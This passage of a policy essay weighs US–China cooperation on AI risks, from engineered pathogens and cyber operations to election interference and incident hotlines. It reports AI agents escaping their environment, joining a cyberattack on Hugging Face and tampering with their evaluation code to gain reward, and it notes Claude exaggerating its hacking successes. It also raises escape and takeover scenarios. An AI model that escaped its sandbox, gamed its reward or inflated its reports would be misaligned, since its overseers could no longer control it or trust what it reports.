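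In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), Hinton said that no government wants AI to take over, and that neither the United States nor China wants it to become easy to create new viruses with AI, so he expects them to cooperate on both. He called countries' interests "anti-aligned" on cyberattacks, fake videos and autonomous weapons, and saw no chance of cooperation there. In Fortune, he instead distinguishes people who misuse AI from an AI that itself becomes a bad actor. By that distinction, making a virus with AI is misuse, as is making a fake video, but the virus could threaten every government at once.

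The cooperation he has in mind is narrower than a treaty. In One Decision's podcast *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he recalled that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent nuclear war even at the height of the Cold War. But he rejected a host's suggestion of a disarmament treaty for AI because he thought AI had too many good uses for anyone to stop developing it. He also thought a state could monitor its rivals only with access to all their servers, which they would never grant. He expects governments to share research on how to make a very intelligent AI that doesn't want to take over.

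His argument rests on four premises, which he mostly leaves unstated:

- The harm reaches every state.
- No state gains by causing it.
- Governments believe this.
- Cooperating gives away no advantage.

### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

The premises can be checked against the record of an existing ban on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. Nearly 190 states have joined, but the convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

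The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969. American officials reasoned that germs act slowly and unpredictably, that American nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly help weaker countries. If Soviet leaders reasoned the same way, neither superpower had much to gain from cheating, and a treaty without inspections looked safe enough.

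The Soviet Union signed the convention and then enlarged its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Western governments did not grasp the size of the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

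The Soviet case contradicts the premise that no state gains, since Soviet planners evidently saw some military value in the weapons. It also shows that the premise of shared harm does not hold for every pathogen. Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so a state can use it on an enemy without infecting its own people. Smallpox spreads, but a government that has secretly vaccinated its population might still expect to suffer less than its victims. Only a highly contagious disease with no ready vaccine threatens everyone alike.

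What Soviet leaders believed about the Americans is less clear. Ken Alibek, who helped to run Biopreparat and moved to the United States in 1992, recalled that he had assumed the Americans were secretly doing the same work. If his superiors thought so too, their problem was partly the doubt of an assurance game, and inspections of American laboratories might have reassured them. If they wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did, inspections would have helped only if violations carried a penalty.

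In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate an inspection protocol. Under the draft, states would have declared their most relevant laboratories and accepted visits to them. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss a real violation, because the same equipment makes vaccines and weapons, and that visits would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The United States still supported the ban on biological weapons and objected only to the protocol. The case fits Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspections well.

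AI could make this worse. A laboratory that makes a weapon needs people, animals and equipment, and may have accidents like the one in Sverdlovsk. If AI lets a smaller staff do the same work, fewer people might defect.

### Why terrorists are the easier case

Governments' interests in preventing biological attacks align best when the threat comes from terrorists. A government that makes biological weapons may hope to use them or to deter others with them, but it would gain very little if a terrorist group released a contagious virus. The disease might reach its own cities within weeks, and the government could not bargain with the group or order it to stop.

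In April 2004, less than three years after the inspection protocol failed, the United States, Russia and China joined a unanimous Security Council vote requiring every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. Each state only had to police people on its own territory, which most governments want to do anyway, and did not have to open its military laboratories to a rival.

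An agreement on AI and pathogens could work the same way. Each government would require its AI companies to test whether their models give dangerous help with biology, and its DNA manufacturers to check what customers order. These manufacturers can refuse to supply parts of a dangerous virus, and many already screen orders voluntarily. Screening would also work against an AI that had escaped control, because the AI would have to order its DNA from somebody unless it had its own laboratory. Hinton gives an engineered virus as one way a hostile AI could get rid of people, since the virus would not affect the AI itself, according to 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), a Chinese translation of a television interview.

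The protection is only as strong as the rules in the laxest country. A terrorist whom an American supplier turns away can try one in a country that requires no checks, and an open-weight model is equally available everywhere. Many of the strongest such models are Chinese, so China's cooperation would matter a great deal. Many states have also been slow to pass the laws that the 2004 resolution requires, usually because they have other priorities. Poorer states may need money and training more than persuasion.

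Even cooperation against terrorists can reveal dangerous information. A thorough test of whether a model can help make a virus has to cover what a weapon maker would need to know. If two governments exchanged such tests, they would be exchanging some of that knowledge, and a copy might leak. They could more safely share results, such as which models failed and which safeguards worked, but each would then have to trust the other's testing.

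### How much AI helps a beginner

The case for urgency assumes that AI makes biological weapons easier to build. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested part of this assumption in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, the study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic code.

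The AI models did not measurably help people complete the whole process, which was the study's main question. In the AI group, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an uncertainty range from 0.74 (a moderate reduction) to 2.62 (more than a doubling).

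This is the best direct evidence available, and it is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but it can't rule out a useful amount of help. The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. Even if AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of showing it. The participants also had much less experience of getting the best out of the models than a determined group could gain with months of practice.

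The models have improved much since then, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of the 2026 generation. Developers have become more worried in their own assessments. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, from June 2026, concludes that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Both conclusions are Anthropic's judgements of its own product, and neither contradicts the trial, whose participants were beginners.

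If AI helps skilled and well-funded groups more than beginners, that is a problem for Hinton's division, because the groups with the most skill and money are often states, and interests align least well on state programmes. Hinton also says that AI can already design new viruses, which is true at least of viruses that infect bacteria. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to write complete genomes for such viruses, and some of them worked. Designing a virus that spreads among people is much harder, and the trial suggests that laboratory skill is another obstacle for most people who might try.

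### When AI agents got out

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that it had lost control of some of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. As Common Dreams recounts, the agents broke out of the environment they were supposed to work in and joined a large group of others in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack went on for days, and nobody noticed until Hugging Face raised the alarm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since reported other cases in which their systems hacked into things they shouldn't have.

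Hinton describes the July attack as cheating, saying that the agents tried to find and alter the code that evaluated them so that they would earn a reward without solving the problem properly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and concluded in August that the attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to understand how the scoring worked. There is no sign that the agents sought power for its own sake, and the loss of control was temporary, because OpenAI could stop them once it knew about the attack. The incident is still good evidence that agents can coordinate to get round the limits set for them, and that their developer may be among the last to find out.

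Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which builds such systems, fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No incident so far has come close to what he forecasts.

The harm in July fell on one company, so it doesn't show that loss of control threatens every state. An AI takeover would threaten every state, almost by definition, and smaller failures fall somewhere between these two cases. According to 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, Hinton compares the Hugging Face attack to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station, and expects an AI equivalent of Chernobyl that may finally bring people to their senses. He doesn't mention the diplomatic response to Chernobyl, which also makes the comparison apt. Radiation from the accident crossed Europe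 in April 1986, and within five months governments had negotiated a convention, signed by both superpowers, that obliges a state to warn others about a nuclear accident that could affect them. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is a step in the same direction. But the 1986 convention only requires a warning after an accident, and it did not stop anyone from running an unsafe reactor.

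Escaped agents, unlike radiation, could also be mistaken for a deliberate attack. If American agents broke into a Chinese bank without orders, the intrusion would look much like an attack by American intelligence, and China would have little reason to believe a denial. A government that had ordered an attack could also blame a runaway AI. Loss of control may therefore be a shared danger that first looks like a hostile act, in an area where the two governments trust each other least.

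### Fearing the same outcome and racing anyway

No government would gain from an AI takeover, but governments do gain from building more capable AI, which creates the danger of one. This is the main difference between loss of control and terrorism. A state that clamps down on terrorists who want pathogens gives up almost nothing it values, while a state that slows its AI industry may give up economic growth, military strength and its position relative to a rival. As in the worked example, a government can fear a catastrophe and still race because it doubts that its rival will hold back.

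American and Chinese leaders express similar concerns. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that President Xi warned in June 2026 of a "loss of control" of AI and a month later called on countries to keep it under human control. Yet his government rejects calls to slow down. Leia Wang, a scholar affiliated with the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that Beijing sees such calls as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

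China has some grounds for suspicion. When Amodei called in September for developers to slow down, he also argued that democracies should keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies so that they would have time to be careful. These aims are compatible for Washington, since a longer lead does allow more caution, but from Beijing's perspective, China would have to accept second place in return for a safety benefit that Americans would control.

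In the American debate, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that hasty regulation would lose the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz remarked that if there were going to be killer robots, he would prefer American ones to Chinese ones. That preference makes sense only if the robots obey their government. Hinton is warning about robots that obey nobody, and Cruz's remark shows how easily the two dangers get confused. A politician who thinks of advanced AI as a weapon will see a rival's lead as the worst outcome and may never ask whether anyone can control it.

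The premise that governments believe in the danger is doubtful and hard to test. Xi's warnings are public, but he has sacrificed nothing by making them. President Trump has dismissed warnings of an AI threat as a "sick conspiracy", although Wang thinks American officials recognise the risks but worry more about competition. Hinton told Zhao that China's leaders probably understand the threat better because many are engineers, and that collaboration with the United States was unlikely while Trump was in power. He suggested that European countries, Singapore and South Korea begin with China and let the Americans join later. But China's refusal to slow down suggests that understanding the danger is not enough. A coalition without the United States would also lack access to the most capable models, on which the research would matter most.

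Governments can point to real disagreement among experts. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of the field, has said that talk of extinction is overhyped and makes for bad policy. Hinton answers that people who gave up jobs at AI companies to warn about the risk deserve more trust than people who profit from denying it. His point about motives is fair, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 1% and 10%, and in the worked example a difference of that size determines whether a state should restrain itself at all. Hinton told Zhao that everyone, himself included, is only guessing. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability in AI would mean.

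In July 2025 Hinton saw no chance of stopping AI development and put all his hope in making AI benevolent. By the autumn of 2026 he wanted to slow the race, and rejected the argument that the West must press on because of China. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that in October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. Such a body would have to limit what states build, so states would have to give up much more than they would under the research exchange he first described.

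### Can rivals share safety without sharing capability?

For that exchange, Hinton proposes that each country set up a research institute with access to the country's most capable AI. The institute would test techniques for making the AI not want to take over, and share the results without revealing how the AI works. He thinks this is possible because making an AI benign is "more or less independent" of making it smarter. GZERO Media (2025) likewise describes preventing a takeover as one of the few areas of AI development where governments might be aligned.

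In AI, safety research can also make systems more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind the raters prefer, came partly out of safety research, but it also turned raw language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. A method that reliably makes an AI do what its developers intend is valuable to companies and armies as well as safety institutes, so a state that discovered one first might hesitate to share it with a rival.

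Nuclear history shows that hesitation in more detail. *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Ding's study of American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with rivals, includes the example of the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s an American official described the idea in public, partly so that the Soviet Union would copy it. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too, and the general idea of a lock revealed nothing about the design of American bombs.

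More advanced locks are built deep into the weapon, so explaining how to fit one means discussing how the weapon works. In the 1990s China showed interest in American help with such technology, but the United States held back for fear of revealing too much. American and Russian scientists did cooperate on the security of nuclear weapons and materials that decade, but only after their laboratories had built working relationships. Ding found that complex technologies required more trust, and applies this finding to proposals for a permissive action link for AI, a technical lock on the use of dangerous systems.

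Hinton's institutes could share ideas more easily than methods that depend on the inside of a particular model. For example, one country might tell another that AI agents had learned to communicate through an unmonitored channel, and both could then watch for it. But researchers who found a way to detect deception inside their best model might have to explain how the model was built before anyone else could use the method. Open-weight models partly solve this problem, because American and Chinese researchers could test a technique together on a model that anyone can download. Each country would still have to check separately whether the technique worked on its stronger, secret models.

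*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui, Thurnherr and colleagues, 2025) compares possible topics by whether joint work could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. It identifies two potentially suitable areas: methods for verifying what AI developers do, and shared protocols, such as common procedures for handling risks. These judgements rest on analysis because there has been little cooperation of this kind to observe. Verification and common procedures would help governments trust each other, but they wouldn't show how to build an AI that doesn't want to take over, which is Hinton's aim.

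Sharing safety research could make restraint harder. In a study that Hatz reviews, Stafford and colleagues modelled technology races and found that investment in safety can increase the overall risk if it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. In the worked example, research that cut the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 3% would turn the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, because each state would be more tempted to race if racing were safer. Sharing safety methods still makes sense, since a race at 3% is better for both states than a race at 5%, but governments can't treat shared research as a substitute for limits.

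They may also disagree about what a safe AI would be. Hinton wants one that cares for people as a mother cares for her baby, and he accepts that the AI would be in charge. Xi wants AI to stay under human control permanently, and American officials want a technology that gives their country the advantage. Although none of them wants a hostile AI to take over, a government that insists on obedience will fund different research from one prepared to rely on an AI's goodwill, and they might not want to adopt each other's discoveries.

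## Cyber operations and election interference

A government that steals a rival's military plans, or helps a friendly party win an election abroad, gains roughly what the other side loses. For this reason Hinton saw no chance of cooperation on cyberattacks and fake videos. The attacker can also deny involvement, so the victim may not know whom to punish. And the damage is usually too small for a state to go to war over, so the threat of massive retaliation that supports nuclear deterrence isn't credible. Even so, rivals have made several agreements about hacking, and at least one seems to have changed a government's behavior for a while.

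### How much AI adds to hacking

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was confident that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. They got into only a few of their targets. The company estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a handful of key decisions. Claude also exaggerated its successes, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders have had trouble checking its account.

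Controlled tests give firmer evidence. One measure is how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that AI models complete 80% of the time. In May 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it estimated this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its earlier estimate of eight, and that two new models had exceeded even the faster trend. These figures are rough because only six of the institute's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them.

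The institute also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. The hardest, called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It has no planted way in, unlike an earlier network that Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat in April, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the median cost of a successful attack as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

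The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more internal access than intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a separate test by a security company, found serious weaknesses in a range of targets but no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

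AI has therefore made skilled attacks on moderately protected networks much cheaper, though the best-defended networks may still be safe. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair their own weaknesses, as OpenAI noted in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A state that gave up the strongest hacking models would therefore lose a tool for defence as well as attack.

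### Espionage, sabotage and crime

Governments' interests conflict most over espionage. In 2015 the United States accused China of stealing the records of 21.5 million people from the agency that manages federal employees, GantNews reported. James Clapper, the head of American intelligence, said he "kind of salutes them for what they did", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. He evidently saw the theft as part of an intelligence agency's job. A complete ban on espionage would also be hard to reconcile with an AI treaty, because inspectors rely on intelligence agencies for tips.

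Sabotage can hurt the attacker too. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that destroyed data on Ukrainian computers and then spread around the world, including to the Russian oil company Rosneft. The US government put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Two rivals might each prefer that neither damages the other's hospitals or power grid in peacetime, but both want to be able to do so in a war.

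Criminals give governments a more obvious reason to cooperate, although some gangs avoid attacking the country that shelters them. After a gang based in Russia forced the shutdown of a major American fuel pipeline in May 2021, President Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that he wanted left alone. In January 2022 Russia arrested 14 alleged members of another gang, REvil, at American request. It invaded Ukraine the next month, and the cooperation ended. Russia could treat the arrests as a favour because the gangs did it little harm.

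### The promise of September 2015

In the best-known agreement between rivals about hacking, Presidents Obama and Xi announced in September 2015 that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies an advantage. Neither promised to stop ordinary spying. According to Rennack and Theohary's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, the two presidents also promised to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, promote norms for state behaviour and set up a high-level dialogue. The dialogue would meet twice a year and review how quickly and well each side had responded to requests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

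The United States said it already refrained from stealing secrets for its companies, so it gave up little. The EastWest Institute's *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?* judged that the agreements contained no new policy but opened the way to practical steps. China had more to give up and was under pressure. In 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking, and in the weeks before Xi's visit, press leaks suggested that Washington was considering sanctions. The Council on Foreign Relations thought the threat seemed to have worked.

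In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen by about 90% in two years. The decline began in 2014, before the agreement, so the agreement can't explain all of it. China was also reorganising its armed forces, whose hackers had been careless and easy to identify. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, and more skilled spies might have escaped notice. The sharpest fall came in the months before the summit, which suggests that American pressure and the approaching deal had some effect.

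The restraint didn't last. In 2018 American officials said that Chinese commercial theft had increased again. In December of that year, prosecutors charged two men with stealing from technology companies on behalf of China's civilian intelligence service. The United States called this a breach of the 2015 promise, but Beijing denied the accusation. By then Washington had imposed tariffs on much of its trade with China, so Beijing probably had less reason to comply to avoid economic punishment. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) still credits the 2015 summit with laying the foundation for an international norm, which the G20 endorsed two months after the summit.

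This record shows that states can cooperate to limit hacking, but only under favourable conditions. The promise was narrow, private companies could watch for violations, and the United States could threaten a penalty it was willing to impose. AI makes it harder to distinguish commercial theft from other theft. The weights of a frontier model are a company's most valuable trade secret, but they are also useful to an army. A government that stole them could claim a national-security purpose, and the 2015 wording does not forbid theft for that purpose.

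### Critical infrastructure and the cybercrime convention

In July 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed at the United Nations on 11 voluntary norms for states' use of information technology. Under one norm, governments should not violate international law by damaging critical infrastructure that serves the public, or knowingly support others who do. The White House referred to the experts' report in its account of the Obama-Xi agreement (Conventus Law, 2015). On 23 December 2015 the UN General Assembly called on all states to follow the report. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

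The norm also has a large gap, because it doesn't clearly prohibit a state from preparing to damage another country's infrastructure. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies said that Chinese state hackers had access to American energy, water and transport networks, in some cases for at least five years, so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. Neither country is known to have deliberately blacked out the other's cities, but fear of retaliation explains this at least as well as a voluntary norm does.

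Governments have gone further on cybercrime and written a binding treaty. The UN General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, and about 70 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. The signatories included China and Russia, which first proposed the treaty, but not the United States. Members must outlaw acts such as hacking and online fraud, and help one another collect electronic evidence. The convention takes effect after 40 ratifications.

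The duty to share evidence covers any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, but states that agree to cooperate against criminals still disagree about who is one. Human-rights groups and technology companies fear that governments will use this duty against journalists and dissidents, whom many countries can imprison for that long. The convention has safeguards, including a right to refuse requests that appear to target political opinions, but each government decides how to apply them.

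### Election interference before AI

Foreign interference in elections is much older than AI. *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (Levin, 2016) lists 117 interventions between 1946 and 2000, 81 by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union or Russia. They affected about one in nine of the 937 competitive elections for national leadership held in that period. The two powers carried out only 53 significant military interventions over the same years.

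Levin counted an act if a government intended it to help or hurt one side in another country's election, and if it involved significant expense or risk, such as a risk to relations between the countries. Secret party funding and public threats to cut off aid count, but general praise for a candidate and neutral help with running an election do not. In 1969, for example, the United States secretly gave millions of dollars to a Thai party. An intervention in the 1953 Philippine election included drugging a candidate before a major press conference.

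On average, an intervention raised the favoured side's share of the vote by about three percentage points. A swing of that size from winner to loser would have changed the result of seven of the 14 American presidential elections from 1960 onwards. Nearly two-thirds of the interventions were secret, but *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (Levin, 2016) found that open ones worked better.

Officials have often defended their interventions by saying that the other side was doing the same. If that were true, each power might have held back once it trusted the other to hold back too, as in an assurance game. But the two powers backed opposite sides in only seven elections. Cold War rivalry affected which parties each considered dangerous, yet the decision to intervene usually seems to have depended on who might win, whether or not the rival was meddling there. A mutual promise not to interfere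 would do little about that motive.

The dataset is limited mainly because some secret operations may never have been revealed. Levin ended it at 2000 to give evidence time to emerge, and he left out China and other powers because their archives were closed or their records incomplete. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin, 2025) extends the dataset to 2014 and increases the number of cases by 37.4%, partly by rechecking the earlier years.

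### What AI adds to persuasion

AI could offer governments a cheaper way to influence foreign voters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on AI persuasion, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, held a text conversation that typically lasted about 14 minutes, and then rated the statement again. The researchers randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a non-political chat, and did not tell them whether their partner was human.

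| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with the non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When the researchers limited AI to human message length and writing speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from volume, since it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and 12 with them. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were poor at telling them apart.

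In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the non-political chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. Five to ten months after the policy experiments, AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

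Nobody in these experiments chose a candidate, so the results can't predict an election. But if votes moved as opinions did, a campaign that held such conversations with a tenth of voters just before polling day would shift the result by about 1.3 points, which could decide a close election. Holding them months earlier would shift it by about 0.2 points. Reaching that many people would be the hard part, because the participants were paid and most voters will not spend 14 minutes arguing with a stranger online.

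A government might not need to approach foreign voters if they already use chatbots from its country. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could influence opinion by choosing which positions their models argue for. A state with power over those companies could do the same abroad. The public may never know, because a slight bias across millions of private conversations is harder to notice than a foreign advertisement.

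### Why governments value a ban differently

A simple promise by the United States and China to stay out of each other's elections would protect the United States more. American voters can change their president, and foreign messages reach them through an open press and largely open platforms. China has no competitive national elections and its censors block most foreign platforms, so it would give up a possible tool and get little in return.

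The Chinese and Russian governments fear information that could turn their people against them. Their term "information security" covers threats from content as well as attacks on networks and data. In a 2009 agreement, members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, including both countries, listed as a threat the spread of information harmful to other states' political systems and "spiritual, moral and cultural environment". In 2011 Russia and China, with two Central Asian states, proposed a UN code of conduct that would have committed governments to curb such information. Western governments saw it as a licence for censorship.

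AI widens this disagreement. Chinese rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". If an American model tells a user in China about the 1989 killings near Tiananmen Square, the developer may consider the answer accurate, while Beijing considers it foreign political interference. A democratic government couldn't promise to prevent such answers without restricting its own companies and citizens. China could more easily promise to control its developers, but other governments would struggle to check that it had done so.

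When the United States recognised the Soviet Union in 1933, the two governments promised not to interfere in each other's internal affairs, and the Soviet government promised not to host groups that sought to overthrow the American government. In 1935 the United States protested that the Soviet Union had broken this promise by hosting a congress of foreign communist parties, including the American one. In 2017, after American intelligence agencies had accused Russia of interfering in the 2016 presidential election, Russian officials proposed a new mutual pledge of non-interference. American officials declined, partly because they expected Russia to use it against American support for democracy abroad.

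### When one model serves many purposes

The same general model may help with hacking and persuasion and also contribute to the shared dangers of engineered pathogens and loss of control, although these have seemed separate so far. OpenAI's August 2026 tests of Astra showed large advances in both writing software and hacking. Hackenburg and colleagues used ordinary commercial models with written instructions in their persuasion experiments. A limit that two governments accept to prevent a pandemic could therefore also take away a weapon or an intelligence tool that one of them values.

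Suppose a joint limit on frontier AI reduces shared dangers by an amount worth 5 to each of two states. The same limit also stops the leading state from extending its advantage in hacking, which would mean a gain of 3 to the leader and a loss of 3 to the follower. The limit is then worth 2 to the leader and 8 to the follower. If the leader's gain and the follower's loss from hacking are each 7 instead, the leader loses 2 by agreeing and the follower gains 12. Together they still gain 10, so the follower could in principle compensate the leader.

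In practice, governments keep their hacking abilities secret, and each may believe it has the advantage. Each would then expect to lose 2 from a limit and would reject it, even though the limit would have left them better off in total. If the limit were a freeze, the follower might be the one needing compensation, as in the earlier example.

The conflict between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe arises here too. A foreign inspector who tested a model's knowledge of biology with the safeguards off could also find out how well it hacks, so a government might refuse the inspection even if it had no interest in biological weapons.

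The coupling sometimes helps, however. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could do harm because they could hack, so an escaped AI with weaker hacking skills would be less dangerous. A government that took loss of control seriously might therefore accept some limit on its own cyber weapons.

### Limits on targets, uses and access

Developers can keep some dangerous abilities out of a model by filtering its training text. In 2025 researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and the AI Security Institute removed material about biological threats from the text they used to train small models. This had little effect on the models' performance in other subjects, and further training did not easily restore the missing knowledge. The models could still use such information if someone supplied it in a conversation. The method suits biological threats because most users don't need to know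 about them. Hacking ability is harder to remove because a model that can write and repair software must understand how software fails.

Governments could instead put some targets off limits, such as hospitals, power grids and the systems that control nuclear weapons, whether or not the attacker uses AI. A victim would usually notice an attack that shut down a hospital, though it may take longer to identify the attacker. Governments could still spy on most other targets. To be stronger than the 2015 UN norm, the agreement would have to forbid intruders from waiting inside a protected network as well as damaging it.

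Election machinery could be on the same list. In 2018 an international commission of former officials and experts proposed a ban on cyberattacks against the technical systems used to run elections. Governments could ban altering voter lists or vote counts without agreeing about propaganda, which would avoid the dispute over information security. China would still gain less from such a ban than the United States, but it would give up less than under a ban on all political influence.

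Limits on how AI is used are easier to announce than to verify. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, but neither government has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). A promise not to use AI for hacking would be even harder to verify, because a victim can sometimes trace an attack to a country but often can't tell how much of the work people did. It would make more sense to ban all attacks on hospitals than only those that use AI.

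The United States and China might agree most easily to restrict criminals' and terrorists' access to AI hacking tools. Each government would keep its own hacking models, while developers would check their customers and give the full capability only to trusted defenders. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that managing misuse was on the planned agenda for November's talks. Such an agreement would resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let the leading powers keep their weapons. Smaller states could object that it left them exposed to both governments and gave them less access to defensive tools.

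Open weights would be the main obstacle. The AI Security Institute estimates that open models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It thinks open-weight models with abilities comparable to the Astra models may appear in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. To keep these abilities from criminals for longer, China would have to stop some of its companies from publishing their strongest models, which are among its main attractions for other countries. It could instead delay publication until defenders had used the models to repair common software. China would lose less influence that way, but attackers could still exploit the old weaknesses wherever nobody had installed the repairs.

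## Hotlines, incident channels and what the United States and China have agreed

Rivals that won't give up hacking tools or frontier models may still agree to warn each other when something goes wrong. Such warnings are confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. Other examples are notices of missile tests and rules for warships that meet at sea.

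Governments accept these measures more readily than arms limits because neither side gains from a war that starts with a misread accident, and neither has to give up a weapon or a lead. The worry that the other side will gain more, which makes a freeze so hard to agree on, hardly comes up. In a discussion published by Brookings (2026), Edelman says the American-Chinese talks on AI rest on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Such measures help with accidents, but because they leave both sides' weapons in place, they don't stop a government that means to attack.

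### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. Each had to keep its equipment working around the clock and get incoming messages to its head of government promptly. The link carried typed text, not speech, and each side wrote in its own language. They encrypted messages with commercially available machines, so neither had to show the other its secret ciphers.

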